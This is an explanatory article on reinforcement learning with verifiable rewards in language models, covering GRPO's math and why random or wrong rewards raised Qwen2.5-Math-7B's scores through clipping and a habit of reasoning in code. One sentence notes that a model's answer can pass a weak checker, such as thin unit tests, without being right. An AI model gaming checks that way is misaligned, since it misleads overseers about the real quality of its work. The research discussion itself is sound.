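# Reinforcement learning with random or spurious rewards in language models, and the role of the base model's prior

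## How reinforcement learning from checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits RLVR with the rise of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

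One result does not fit this description well. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that certain models improved greatly on a mathematics test even when the program gave rewards at random instead of checking the answers. They call a reward spurious if it has little, no or even negative correlation with correctness, so the term also covers rewards for wrong answers. Researchers have since debated where the improvement comes from, a question that depends partly on details of the training algorithm and partly on what the model could do before training.

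### The model before reinforcement learning

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a stop token or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can lead to many different answers. In the reinforcement learning terms used in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), the text so far is the state, the choice of the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

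Most of what a model can do comes from pre-training, in which developers adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, was pre-trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Mid-training continues this training on a much smaller selection of high-quality, task-focused text, which can include a lot of mathematics. Developers may then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its mathematics model, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), on 776,000 problems paired with solutions, some in ordinary prose, some as programs and some mixing reasoning with calls to software tools.

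Reinforcement learning can start after any of these stages. Here, "base model" means the model just before the reinforcement learning under study, whatever training it has already had. Its *prior* consists of the probabilities it assigns to possible answers and to ways of reaching them. Two base models can solve the same share of problems and still have different priors. For example, one might write nearly all its solutions in prose while the other writes most of them as equations.

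The prior matters more in RLVR than in supervised fine-tuning. A fine-tuning example can show the model a solution it would never have produced, but RLVR trains only on the model's own answers. As Clay and colleagues point out, the model hardly ever samples a solution method with negligible prior probability, so that method hardly ever earns a reward. The model samples common methods constantly.

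### One training step

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. The Tulu 3 developers replaced the reward model with a verification function and kept the rest of the method. For mathematics, this function is a rule-based program such as Math-Verify, the example given in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025). For code it can be a set of unit tests, and for formal logic a proof checker. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method's chief advantage is that it has no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. The remaining danger, according to the guide, is that an answer can pass the check without being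 right, as when a program satisfies a weak set of tests.

Suppose a model is being trained on the problem of finding the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13. The training step starts by sampling a group of complete answers, or *rollouts*, from the current model, say eight. A checker extracts the final answer from each rollout and gives a reward of 1 if it matches 3√13 and 0 otherwise. The checker ignores the working, so a rollout that reaches 3√13 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that derives it correctly. The algorithm then converts the eight rewards into eight *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group. Finally, it changes the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages become more probable in their contexts and the tokens of rollouts with negative advantages become less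 probable. In practice, one step covers a batch of problems, and the next step samples new rollouts from the changed model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of this research uses, takes its name from the way it computes advantages. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO as a way to do without that network: the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. (The DeepSeekMath developers still scored answers with a learned reward model; the combination of GRPO with a checker came later.) For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

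$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An advantage is thus a purely local comparison, a rollout's worth relative to its peers for the same prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason why GRPO usually runs with many samples per prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64.

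Suppose six of the eight rollouts give 3√13. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. The rarer outcome has the larger advantage in magnitude, and the eight advantages add up to zero because the mean is subtracted from each reward. If all eight rollouts were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the standard deviation would be zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes in its definitions a small constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero and makes every advantage in such a group zero. The model learns nothing from that group, so with a correct checker it can learn from a problem only if it sometimes solves it and sometimes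 fails.

### The clipped objective

The advantages enter a formula that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible. In the DeepSeekMath version, with y_i for the i-th rollout and |y_i| for its length in tokens, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big\{\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big\}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)\right]$$

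θ is the model's weights, and π_θ is the model with those weights. The 𝔼 is an average over problems and groups of rollouts, and the two sums average over the rollouts in a group and the tokens in a rollout. ρ_{i,t} is the probability that the model now gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it gave that token when it produced the rollout. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become ten per cent more likely. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage A_i, whether it is part of a decisive step or only punctuation.

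The "clip" function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, and a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.50, raising its probability increases J only until it reaches 0.60. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases J only until it reaches 0.40. Because J uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes the incentive only for changes that have already gone far enough in the intended direction, and a token whose probability has moved the wrong way is still fully corrected. A probability can still move past these limits, because updates to other tokens can change it too. The limits are also proportional to the starting probability, so tokens that were already likely can move further in absolute terms. One of the main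 explanations of the random-reward gains starts from this asymmetry.

Clipping can affect training only if the algorithm makes several updates from one set of rollouts. At the first update, the model is the same one that produced the rollouts, so every ratio is exactly 1. DeepSeekMath made a single update per set, so clipping had no effect.

The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The penalty is meant to keep the model's language from deteriorating as it learns to collect rewards. Versions of GRPO differ in these details. For example, the formula in Chen and colleagues has neither the penalty nor the division by length.

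### How researchers measure the result

Models are usually scored by their accuracy on a set of test problems, with one answer per problem. This is pass@1, a special case of *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 30%, but its pass@16 is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. Training that lifted the success rate from 30% to 80% would raise pass@1 by 50 percentage points but barely change pass@16. Comparing the two therefore helps to distinguish a model that has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve from one that can now solve problems it almost never solved before. The same formula applies to the groups of rollouts sampled during training. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing a correct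 answer, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance.

*Policy entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is low when repeated samples from the same prompt are nearly identical, and high when they vary a lot. It does not depend on whether the outputs are correct, so a model that gives the same wrong output almost every time has very low entropy.

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

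- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other fields. The distance problem above is one of its easier items.
- AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of contests for school pupils.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the harder round for pupils who do well in the AMC. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One question from 2025, which Clay and colleagues use in their experiments, asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. (There are 117.)

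A gain of a few points means less on a small test, because each question counts for more. One problem on MATH-500 is worth 0.2 percentage points, while one question on a year's two AIME papers, which have 30 questions in total, is worth 3.3. Researchers often average over several attempts per question to reduce noise, and Shao and colleagues average eight for AMC. As an example of the gains from ordinary training, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the full MATH test in 2024.

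### What should happen when a coin decides the reward

A coin flip can replace the checker for the same eight rollouts, six of which are correct. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0. If four flips come up heads, three of them on correct rollouts, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is either +1 or −1.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward from checker | Advantage | Reward from coin | Advantage |
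|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 8 | wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

With the checker, the advantages of the six correct rollouts sum to about +3.5. With the coin, they sum to zero because three are positive and three are negative, and the advantages of the two wrong rollouts also sum to zero.

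There are 70 ways to place four heads on eight rollouts. In 40 of them, three heads fall on correct rollouts, as in the table, and the advantages of the correct rollouts add up to 0. In 15, all four heads fall on correct rollouts and the sum is +2. In the other 15, only two do and the sum is −2. The average over all 70 is therefore zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that when a fair coin sets the rewards, the advantage of any rollout is symmetric around zero, whatever the group size. Reversing every coin result in a group changes each reward r to 1 − r and the mean m to 1 − m, so r − m changes sign while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage therefore changes sign. The reversed pattern is exactly as likely as the original, so the average advantage over all patterns is zero. The average is also zero with a biased coin. Every rollout has the same chance of being rewarded, so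 all have the same expected advantage, which must be zero because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

When a model is good, most of the answers that random rewards favour are correct, but Shao and colleagues reject this as the reason such rewards help. Subtracting the mean reward penalises the unrewarded rollouts, and most of those are correct too. In the table, three of the four rewarded rollouts are correct, and so are three of the four penalised ones.

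Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering whole policies. When a fair coin sets the reward, a model that solves every problem and one that writes gibberish both earn one half on average. No change to the weights can raise the expected reward, so the true policy gradient, the direction of change that would raise it fastest, is zero. Mao and colleagues prove that if the rewards are independent of the answers and of everything earlier in training, swapping the answer key for any other would leave the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. Even if the model improves in such a run, it has learned nothing from the rewards about which answers are right. Neither argument applies to a reward for wrong answers, which does carry information about correctness but pushes the model toward wrong answers. If the two wrong rollouts in the example agreed with each other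 and the checker rewarded their answer, they would get +1.73 each and the correct ones −0.58.

Even when the average is zero, the weights can change considerably in any one run. Each toss in the table produces full-strength updates that make some rollouts more likely and others less likely, so the weights change randomly, and accuracy may change with them. Oertell and colleagues therefore expect a flat training curve only when averaging over seeds (repeated runs with different random draws). A single run can finish higher than it started without contradicting the mathematics. A rise in the average over many runs is harder to explain. It requires either that some part of the algorithm other than the advantage pushes in a consistent direction or that random changes to the weights help accuracy more than they hurt it.

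## What happened when the rewards were random or wrong

Shao and colleagues tried the coin toss on a real model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and compared it with four other ways of setting the reward. Alibaba made this model by training a general Qwen2.5 model further on mathematics. They chose it because it was already strong at mathematics, was small enough to train many times, and had been the starting point for much of the earlier research on RLVR. The model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 70.8% after 300 steps of training on random rewards.

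### Five ways to set the reward

The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. At each step the model produced 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions. The algorithm updated the weights eight times from these 1,024 rollouts, so clipping could influence the outcome. Shao and colleagues dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference model (β is 0 in the GRPO formula), partly because the penalty would have made the effect of the reward harder to isolate.

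Every reward was either 1 or 0:

- **Ground truth.** A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the known correct one. This is ordinary RLVR.
- **Majority vote.** Before training, the base model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. A rollout earns 1 if it matches the label, whether or not the label is right.
- **Format.** A rollout earns 1 if it has anything at all inside \boxed{}, the typesetting command that the standard Qwen2.5-Math prompt tells the model to put around its final answer.
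- **Incorrect labels.** Shao and colleagues label the questions by majority vote, keep only those where the vote is wrong, and give 1 to rollouts that match the wrong label.
- **Random.** Each rollout earns 1 with a fixed probability, 0.5 in the main experiment, whatever it contains.

The incorrect-label reward used the base model's most common answers as labels, but only on questions where those answers were wrong. It was therefore the majority-vote reward restricted to questions where the majority answer was wrong, and the model never lost reward for correctly answering a question it usually got right. This run also used a different set of questions from the other runs, and they were harder for this model, which makes a close comparison difficult.

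Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding matches to wrong labels might help. Many wrong labels are close to the true answer, so a rollout that reaches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. A rollout can also match a label only if the checker finds an answer in it, so the reward encourages the model to present its answers in a form the checker can find.

### The gains on MATH-500

| Reward | Final score | Gain in points | Share of the ground-truth gain |
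|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | 47% |

A gain of 21.4 points on this test means 107 more problems solved, which is far too many to be noise in the test itself. The baseline is disputable, though, because the same untrained model scores higher with some other prompts.

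The order of the last two rows depends on when training stops. All five rewards raised the score within the first 50 steps, but the random run climbed more slowly than the rest. Halfway through training, at step 150, the format run led the random run by 71.4% to 65.0%, but it later lost about eight points.

Shao and colleagues report similar trends on AMC. However, the AMC gains quoted in their text for the format, incorrect-label and random rewards are identical to the MATH-500 gains. This looks like a copying error, so the exact sizes of the AMC gains are best ignored.

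They also varied the probability of a random reward. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001, accuracy fluctuated for a while, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. The probability affected how soon accuracy rose. The result at 0.001 is the most surprising, because a group of 16 rollouts contains a reward only about 1.6% of the time, so on average only one of the 64 questions in a step affects the weights. In that question's group, one rollout picked by chance has an advantage of about +3.87, and the other fifteen have −0.26 each.

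With a probability of 0, every advantage is zero, and the score did not move.

These gains are harder to attribute to luck than a gain in a single run would be. They were similar in size across four different reward probabilities, and when Shao and colleagues repeated the standard random-reward run with several seeds, the improvement was consistent. When they prevented clipping, there was no improvement on average, which made clipping the most likely cause.

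### Old and new AIME papers

The harder AIME questions separate the rewards more clearly. On the 2024 exams, ground-truth training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points. The format reward raised it by 10.3 points, and the incorrect-label and random rewards each raised it by 10.2 points, or about three questions.

On AIME 2025, the weaker rewards lost most of their benefit. Ground-truth rewards clearly did best, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points on AIME may not be meaningful, so some of these results can't be distinguished from no change.

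The AIME organisers wrote the 2025 questions after every model in the study had been released, so no model could have trained on them. Shao and colleagues speculate that the new questions are further from what Qwen learned in pre-training, so spurious rewards have little existing knowledge to bring out. The same pattern would appear if the model had already seen the older questions and training on almost any reward helped it recall them. The AIME scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but they do show that random rewards came much closer to matching correct ones on old questions than on new ones.

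### Other models

Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same set-up and the same five rewards. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four came from Meta's Llama 3 family, and two were OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Some had only been pre-trained, while others had also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Stage | MATH-500 before RLVR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
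| Qwen2.5 7B | pre-trained | 41.6% | clear gains from ground truth, majority vote, format and incorrect labels |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | pre-trained | 3.0% | clear gains from the same four rewards |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pre-trained | – | little or no gain from spurious rewards |
| Llama 3.2 3B | pre-trained | – | little or no gain from spurious rewards |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 36.8% | gains from ground truth and majority vote, not from spurious rewards |
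| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 36.8% | little or no gain from spurious rewards |
| OLMo 2 7B | pre-trained | 9.0% | gains from ground truth only |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | supervised fine-tuning | 21.4% | gains from ground truth only; losses from format and incorrect labels |

(For the models with a dash, Shao and colleagues plot the starting score without printing a figure.)

The two OLMo 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are the most informative comparisons because they improved when the reward was correct, which shows that the training set-up worked for them. They did not improve with random or wrong rewards, and the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model got worse under two of these. Every reward other than ground truth, including majority voting, failed on at least one model outside the Qwen family, often leaving scores flat or lower.

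Even within the Qwen family, the random reward was less reliable than the other rewards. Shao and colleagues report that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly except with the random reward, and that smaller models were less likely to benefit from it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller of the two mathematics models, started to improve with the random reward only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. The evidence for large gains from random rewards is therefore strongest for a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

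On AIME, only three of the eight models gained noticeably from any reward. The two general Qwen2.5 models gained from some of the weaker rewards, such as the format reward for the 1.5B model and incorrect labels for the 7B model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained only from ground truth and majority voting. As with the mathematics models, scores and gains were lower on AIME 2025.

Models from the same family tended to respond similarly, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pre-training data. They argue that spurious rewards can only strengthen behaviors a model already has, and that Qwen2.5-Math has an unusually useful one, which is writing out solutions as program code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% after.

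They also tried three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning by their developers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly improved with any reward, including ground truth, probably because the earlier training had already produced the available gains. The third, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the Tulu 3 recipe, improved slightly on MATH-500 with correct rewards. The two Qwen results are weak evidence about spurious rewards, since a model that doesn't respond to correct rewards is unlikely to respond to random ones.

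### One training example and voting on the test questions

Other researchers had already found that RLVR could work with surprisingly little supervision, and much of their evidence came from Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tested two of the earlier methods on a wider range of models.

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single problem with its correct answer, repeated throughout the run. When Shao and colleagues did the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH-500 score rose by 26.0 points, nearly as much as with majority-vote labels for the whole training set. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced by Zuo and colleagues (2025), needs no correct answers. The model trains on the test questions, and a rollout earns a reward if it agrees with the majority of the model's current answers. By contrast, the majority-vote reward described above used labels that the base model fixed once,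 before training, on a separate and much larger set of questions.

Both methods did about as well as ground-truth rewards on the Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models. On Llama and OLMo 2 they often produced no gain, with a few exceptions.

The failures of one-example training are weaker evidence than they appear. Shao and colleagues used the same training problem for every model, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that different models may need different problems. They also left out a term that Wang and colleagues had included in the training objective to affect policy entropy. These choices can matter a great deal. The general Qwen2.5 7B model reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in their version, compared with 71.2% for the checkpoint that Wang and colleagues had released. For test-time reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues used the original code and settings without tuning them for the new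 models. Tuning might therefore produce some of the missing gains on Llama and OLMo 2.

Still, a researcher who tested either method only on Qwen would have seen no sign that it might fail on other models. Shao and colleagues list recent papers that rely mainly or entirely on Qwen results. They advise researchers to test new training methods on several model families with different pre-training, and to use format and random rewards as baselines. In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they describe spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. If a new reward raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points and a random reward does the same, the gain is not evidence that the new reward carries useful information.

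It is unclear how far the warning applies to the largest commercial models. Each run in the study took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, argues in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects, 2025) that academic experiments use so little computing power that they mostly bring out what a model can already do, and that reinforcement learning at a much larger scale could teach new behaviour. He guesses that OpenAI spent 1–3% of computing power on post-training for its o1 model and 10–30% for the later o3.

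### How the paper changed

The main reported gains changed during the first weeks. Shao, Li and colleagues claimed gains of 15 to 20 points or more when they announced the finding in a blog post in May 2025. Lambert's article from the same week lists the gains in full. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote an abstract with different figures, apparently from a draft written between the announcement and the 12 June version.

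| Reward | May 2025 | Abstract quoted by Chandak and colleagues | 12 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| One example | 21.4 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Incorrect labels | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Format | 19.8 | 16.4 | 13.8 |
| Random | 15.8 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

The gain from the format reward shrank and the gain from the random reward grew, which reversed their ranking. Longer training may be part of the reason, since in the June version the random run was 15.6 points above its starting score at step 150, close to the figure from May. In all three sets, every reward helped this model a lot and ground truth helped it most. A difference of a few points between two spurious rewards should be given little weight.

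The explanation also changed, at least in emphasis. In the June abstract, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work and offered only the hypothesis that training brings out reasoning learned in pre-training. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the effect to a "clipping bias" in GRPO, which can strengthen behaviour to which the base model already gives high probability. They present code reasoning as a case study of such behaviour. They make the same claim in the ICML abstract, and the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points are unchanged.

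Lambert had already written in Interconnects in May 2025 that he suspected clipping. Shao and colleagues included a derivation and an experiment in their June version, although they still called the explanation a conjecture and allowed that other factors might contribute. They became blunter about the gains in later abstracts, warning that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any real improvement in capability.

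## The view that training brings out a habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to strategies that the model learned in pre-training. They argue that training without useful feedback makes the model use one of these strategies more often. If the strategy works well for that model, the model's score rises, although it may have learned no new reasoning skill. If the strategy works badly, or the model never had it, the same training has no effect or does harm. That would explain why random and wrong rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama or OLMo 2.

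The strategy they found in Qwen2.5-Math is code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a program and then writes what the program would print, without running it. They do not claim it accounts for the whole gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checkers, lists three explanations that still compete: the code habit combined with clipping, leaked test questions, and the general strength of the model.

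### A program that never runs

When the question is the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), Qwen2.5-Math-7B produces an answer with this outline:

1. It states the distance formula and substitutes the coordinates.
2. It announces that it will compute the result using Python.
3. It writes a short program that takes the differences between the coordinates, computes the square root of the sum of their squares and prints it.
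4. It writes "output: 10.816653826391969".
5. It rounds this to 10.82, then simplifies √117 to √(9 × 13) and gives 3√13 as the final answer.

The model had no access to a Python interpreter. It generated the "output" token by token, like the rest of the answer, yet the number is correct to the last digit. The final answer, 3√13, doesn't depend on that number because it follows from the algebra in the last step.

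The invented output can also be wrong. Asked to convert 999 to base six, the model wrote a suitable program but gave its output as 4323 instead of 4343. When Shao and colleagues changed 999 to 1000, the model wrote much the same program and got the correct answer, 4344. They then reworded the original question, asking how to write a count of 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5. This time the model used no code, did the divisions in prose and got 4343.

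They suspect that the model saw many questions with code solutions in pre-training, and that it writes code when a new question resembles them. They tried the rewording on just three questions, all about base six, so this is only a plausible guess about where the habit came from.

### Accuracy with and without code

Shao and colleagues measured the habit in the models before RLVR by counting the MATH-500 answers that contained Python code and comparing their accuracy with that of the other answers.

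| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% (or 28.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

They give two values for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, 35.0% in their table and 28.0% in their introduction. The lower one is almost certainly right. Combined with the other figures it gives the model's overall score of 49.4%, whereas 35.0% would give 51.8%. (The share of answers without code happens to be 35.0%, which may be how the wrong number got into the table.)

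The two mathematics models did much better with code than without it. The general Qwen2.5 7B model and the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model used code even more often but did worse with it. However, their scores without code are based on only 39 answers for Qwen2.5 7B and 10 for OLMo 2. The other models Shao and colleagues examined, including both instruction-tuned Llama models, wrote no code.

These comparisons don't show that writing code makes a model's answers more accurate. A model may write code mainly for questions that ask for a routine calculation, and those may be easier with or without code.

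### Where the gains came from

Within 15 steps of training, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose to about 90% under every reward except the random one. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Under ground-truth rewards, it later fell, while the model's accuracy when reasoning in ordinary language improved.

Shao and colleagues also compared the model's answers to the 500 test questions before training and after 150 steps, noting whether each answer used code. The last column below gives the part of the total gain that came from questions where the model switched from language to code, calculated from the counts and accuracies they report.

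| Reward | Score at step 150 | Answers with code | Switched from language to code | Share of gain from these questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 325 | – | – |
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 237 | 72 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 362 | 119 | 50% |
| Incorrect labels | 73.6% | 430 | 129 | 59% |
| Format | 71.4% | 466 | 152 | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 410 | 142 | 82% |

Shao and colleagues report that switching to code accounts for 58.3% of the gain on average, but the share varies widely between rewards. It is most of the gain under random rewards and only a quarter under ground truth. With ground truth, the model used code less often after training, and the largest part of its gain, 43%, came from questions it answered in language both before and after. Correct rewards therefore seem to have improved the model in a way that random ones did not.

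The shares measure where the gains occurred, not what caused them. In the random-reward run, accuracy rose by 45.1 points on the questions that switched from language to code. It rose by slightly more, 48.5 points, on the 33 questions that the model answered in language both times. That group is small and its questions may have been easy, but the model clearly could improve without switching. Random rewards made the model use code more often but did not make it better at using code, since accuracy fell by 3.3 points on the 268 questions that it answered with code both times.

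The same breakdown gives the opposite result for the general Qwen2.5 7B model, which is bad at code. It gained 30.6 points on average from the rewards that changed its strategy, and 93.9% of that gain came from questions where it switched from code to natural language. Its use of code fell under ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards. Unlike random rewards, all three depend on the final answer, so they can favour whichever strategy reaches the rewarded answer more often.

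### Forcing the model to use code

If code itself raises accuracy, making the model use it more should raise the score without any reward for correctness. Shao and colleagues first tested this with a prompt, forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" and leaving the weights unchanged.

| Model | Change in points | Score with Python prompt | Score with usual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
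| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B partly answers the worry that code looked accurate only because the model used it on easy questions. When the model was free to choose whether to write code, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct. With the forced opening, it scored 64.4% on the whole test, including the questions it would otherwise have answered in language. If easy questions were the only explanation, the score should have dropped below 60.9%.

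Still, the sentence must do more than increase the use of code. Qwen2.5 7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and only 24 of its correct answers came without it. Losing all 24 would have lowered the score by 4.8 points, but it fell by 19.4. Most of the drop was therefore on questions that the model had already been answering with code. Perhaps it does worse when it has to start writing a program before reasoning through the problem.

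Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually sensitive to prompts of any kind. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports that a prompt of "lorem ipsum", meaningless placeholder text, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, to 68.8%. Since this irrelevant text helped more than the instruction to use Python, it is hard to be confident that the 15-point gain from that instruction came from code.

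The second test avoids this problem because it used RLVR and kept the prompt the same. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any answer that contained the word "python" and 0 to the rest. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. Both mathematics models improved at least as much as they had with the Python prompt, while the other models improved little. These large gains, from a reward that did not depend on correctness, are the best evidence that code reasoning matters for the two mathematics models.

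### Penalising code

In a third test, Shao and colleagues discouraged code instead of encouraging it. They changed several of the original rewards so that a rollout earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". If the gains come from code, this change should remove them.

When code was banned, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved with the format reward. With incorrect labels, it still gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without the ban, and its gains on the harder AMC and AIME questions shrank but did not disappear. Ground-truth rewards also continued to help. An increase in code can therefore explain the effect of the format reward much better than that of incorrect labels.

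Even the format result is ambiguous. The ban on code pushes the model away from its more accurate strategy, which should lower the score whatever else the training does. The format reward may still have helped in some other way, and the harm from losing code may have cancelled the benefit.

The ban had the opposite effect on models that used code badly. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 model got worse under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when the ban was added to them. Qwen2.5 7B also often did better with the ban than without it. This fits the general claim that the result depends on which of a model's existing strategies it uses more.

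Shao and colleagues did not combine the ban on code with random rewards, the case that most needs explaining. Such a test would be hard to interpret anyway. If only answers without code can receive a reward, the reward is no longer random, because it encourages the model to avoid code.

### Less repetition, and other gains without code

Shao and colleagues suggest that training might also change a second habit, repetition. Before RLVR, the Qwen2.5-Math models produce more repetitive answers than Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models do, and an answer that keeps repeating itself may never reach a result. Shao and colleagues trained models with a reward of 0 for any answer that contained the same string of text more than ten times, and 1 for every other answer. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models improved very little or got worse.

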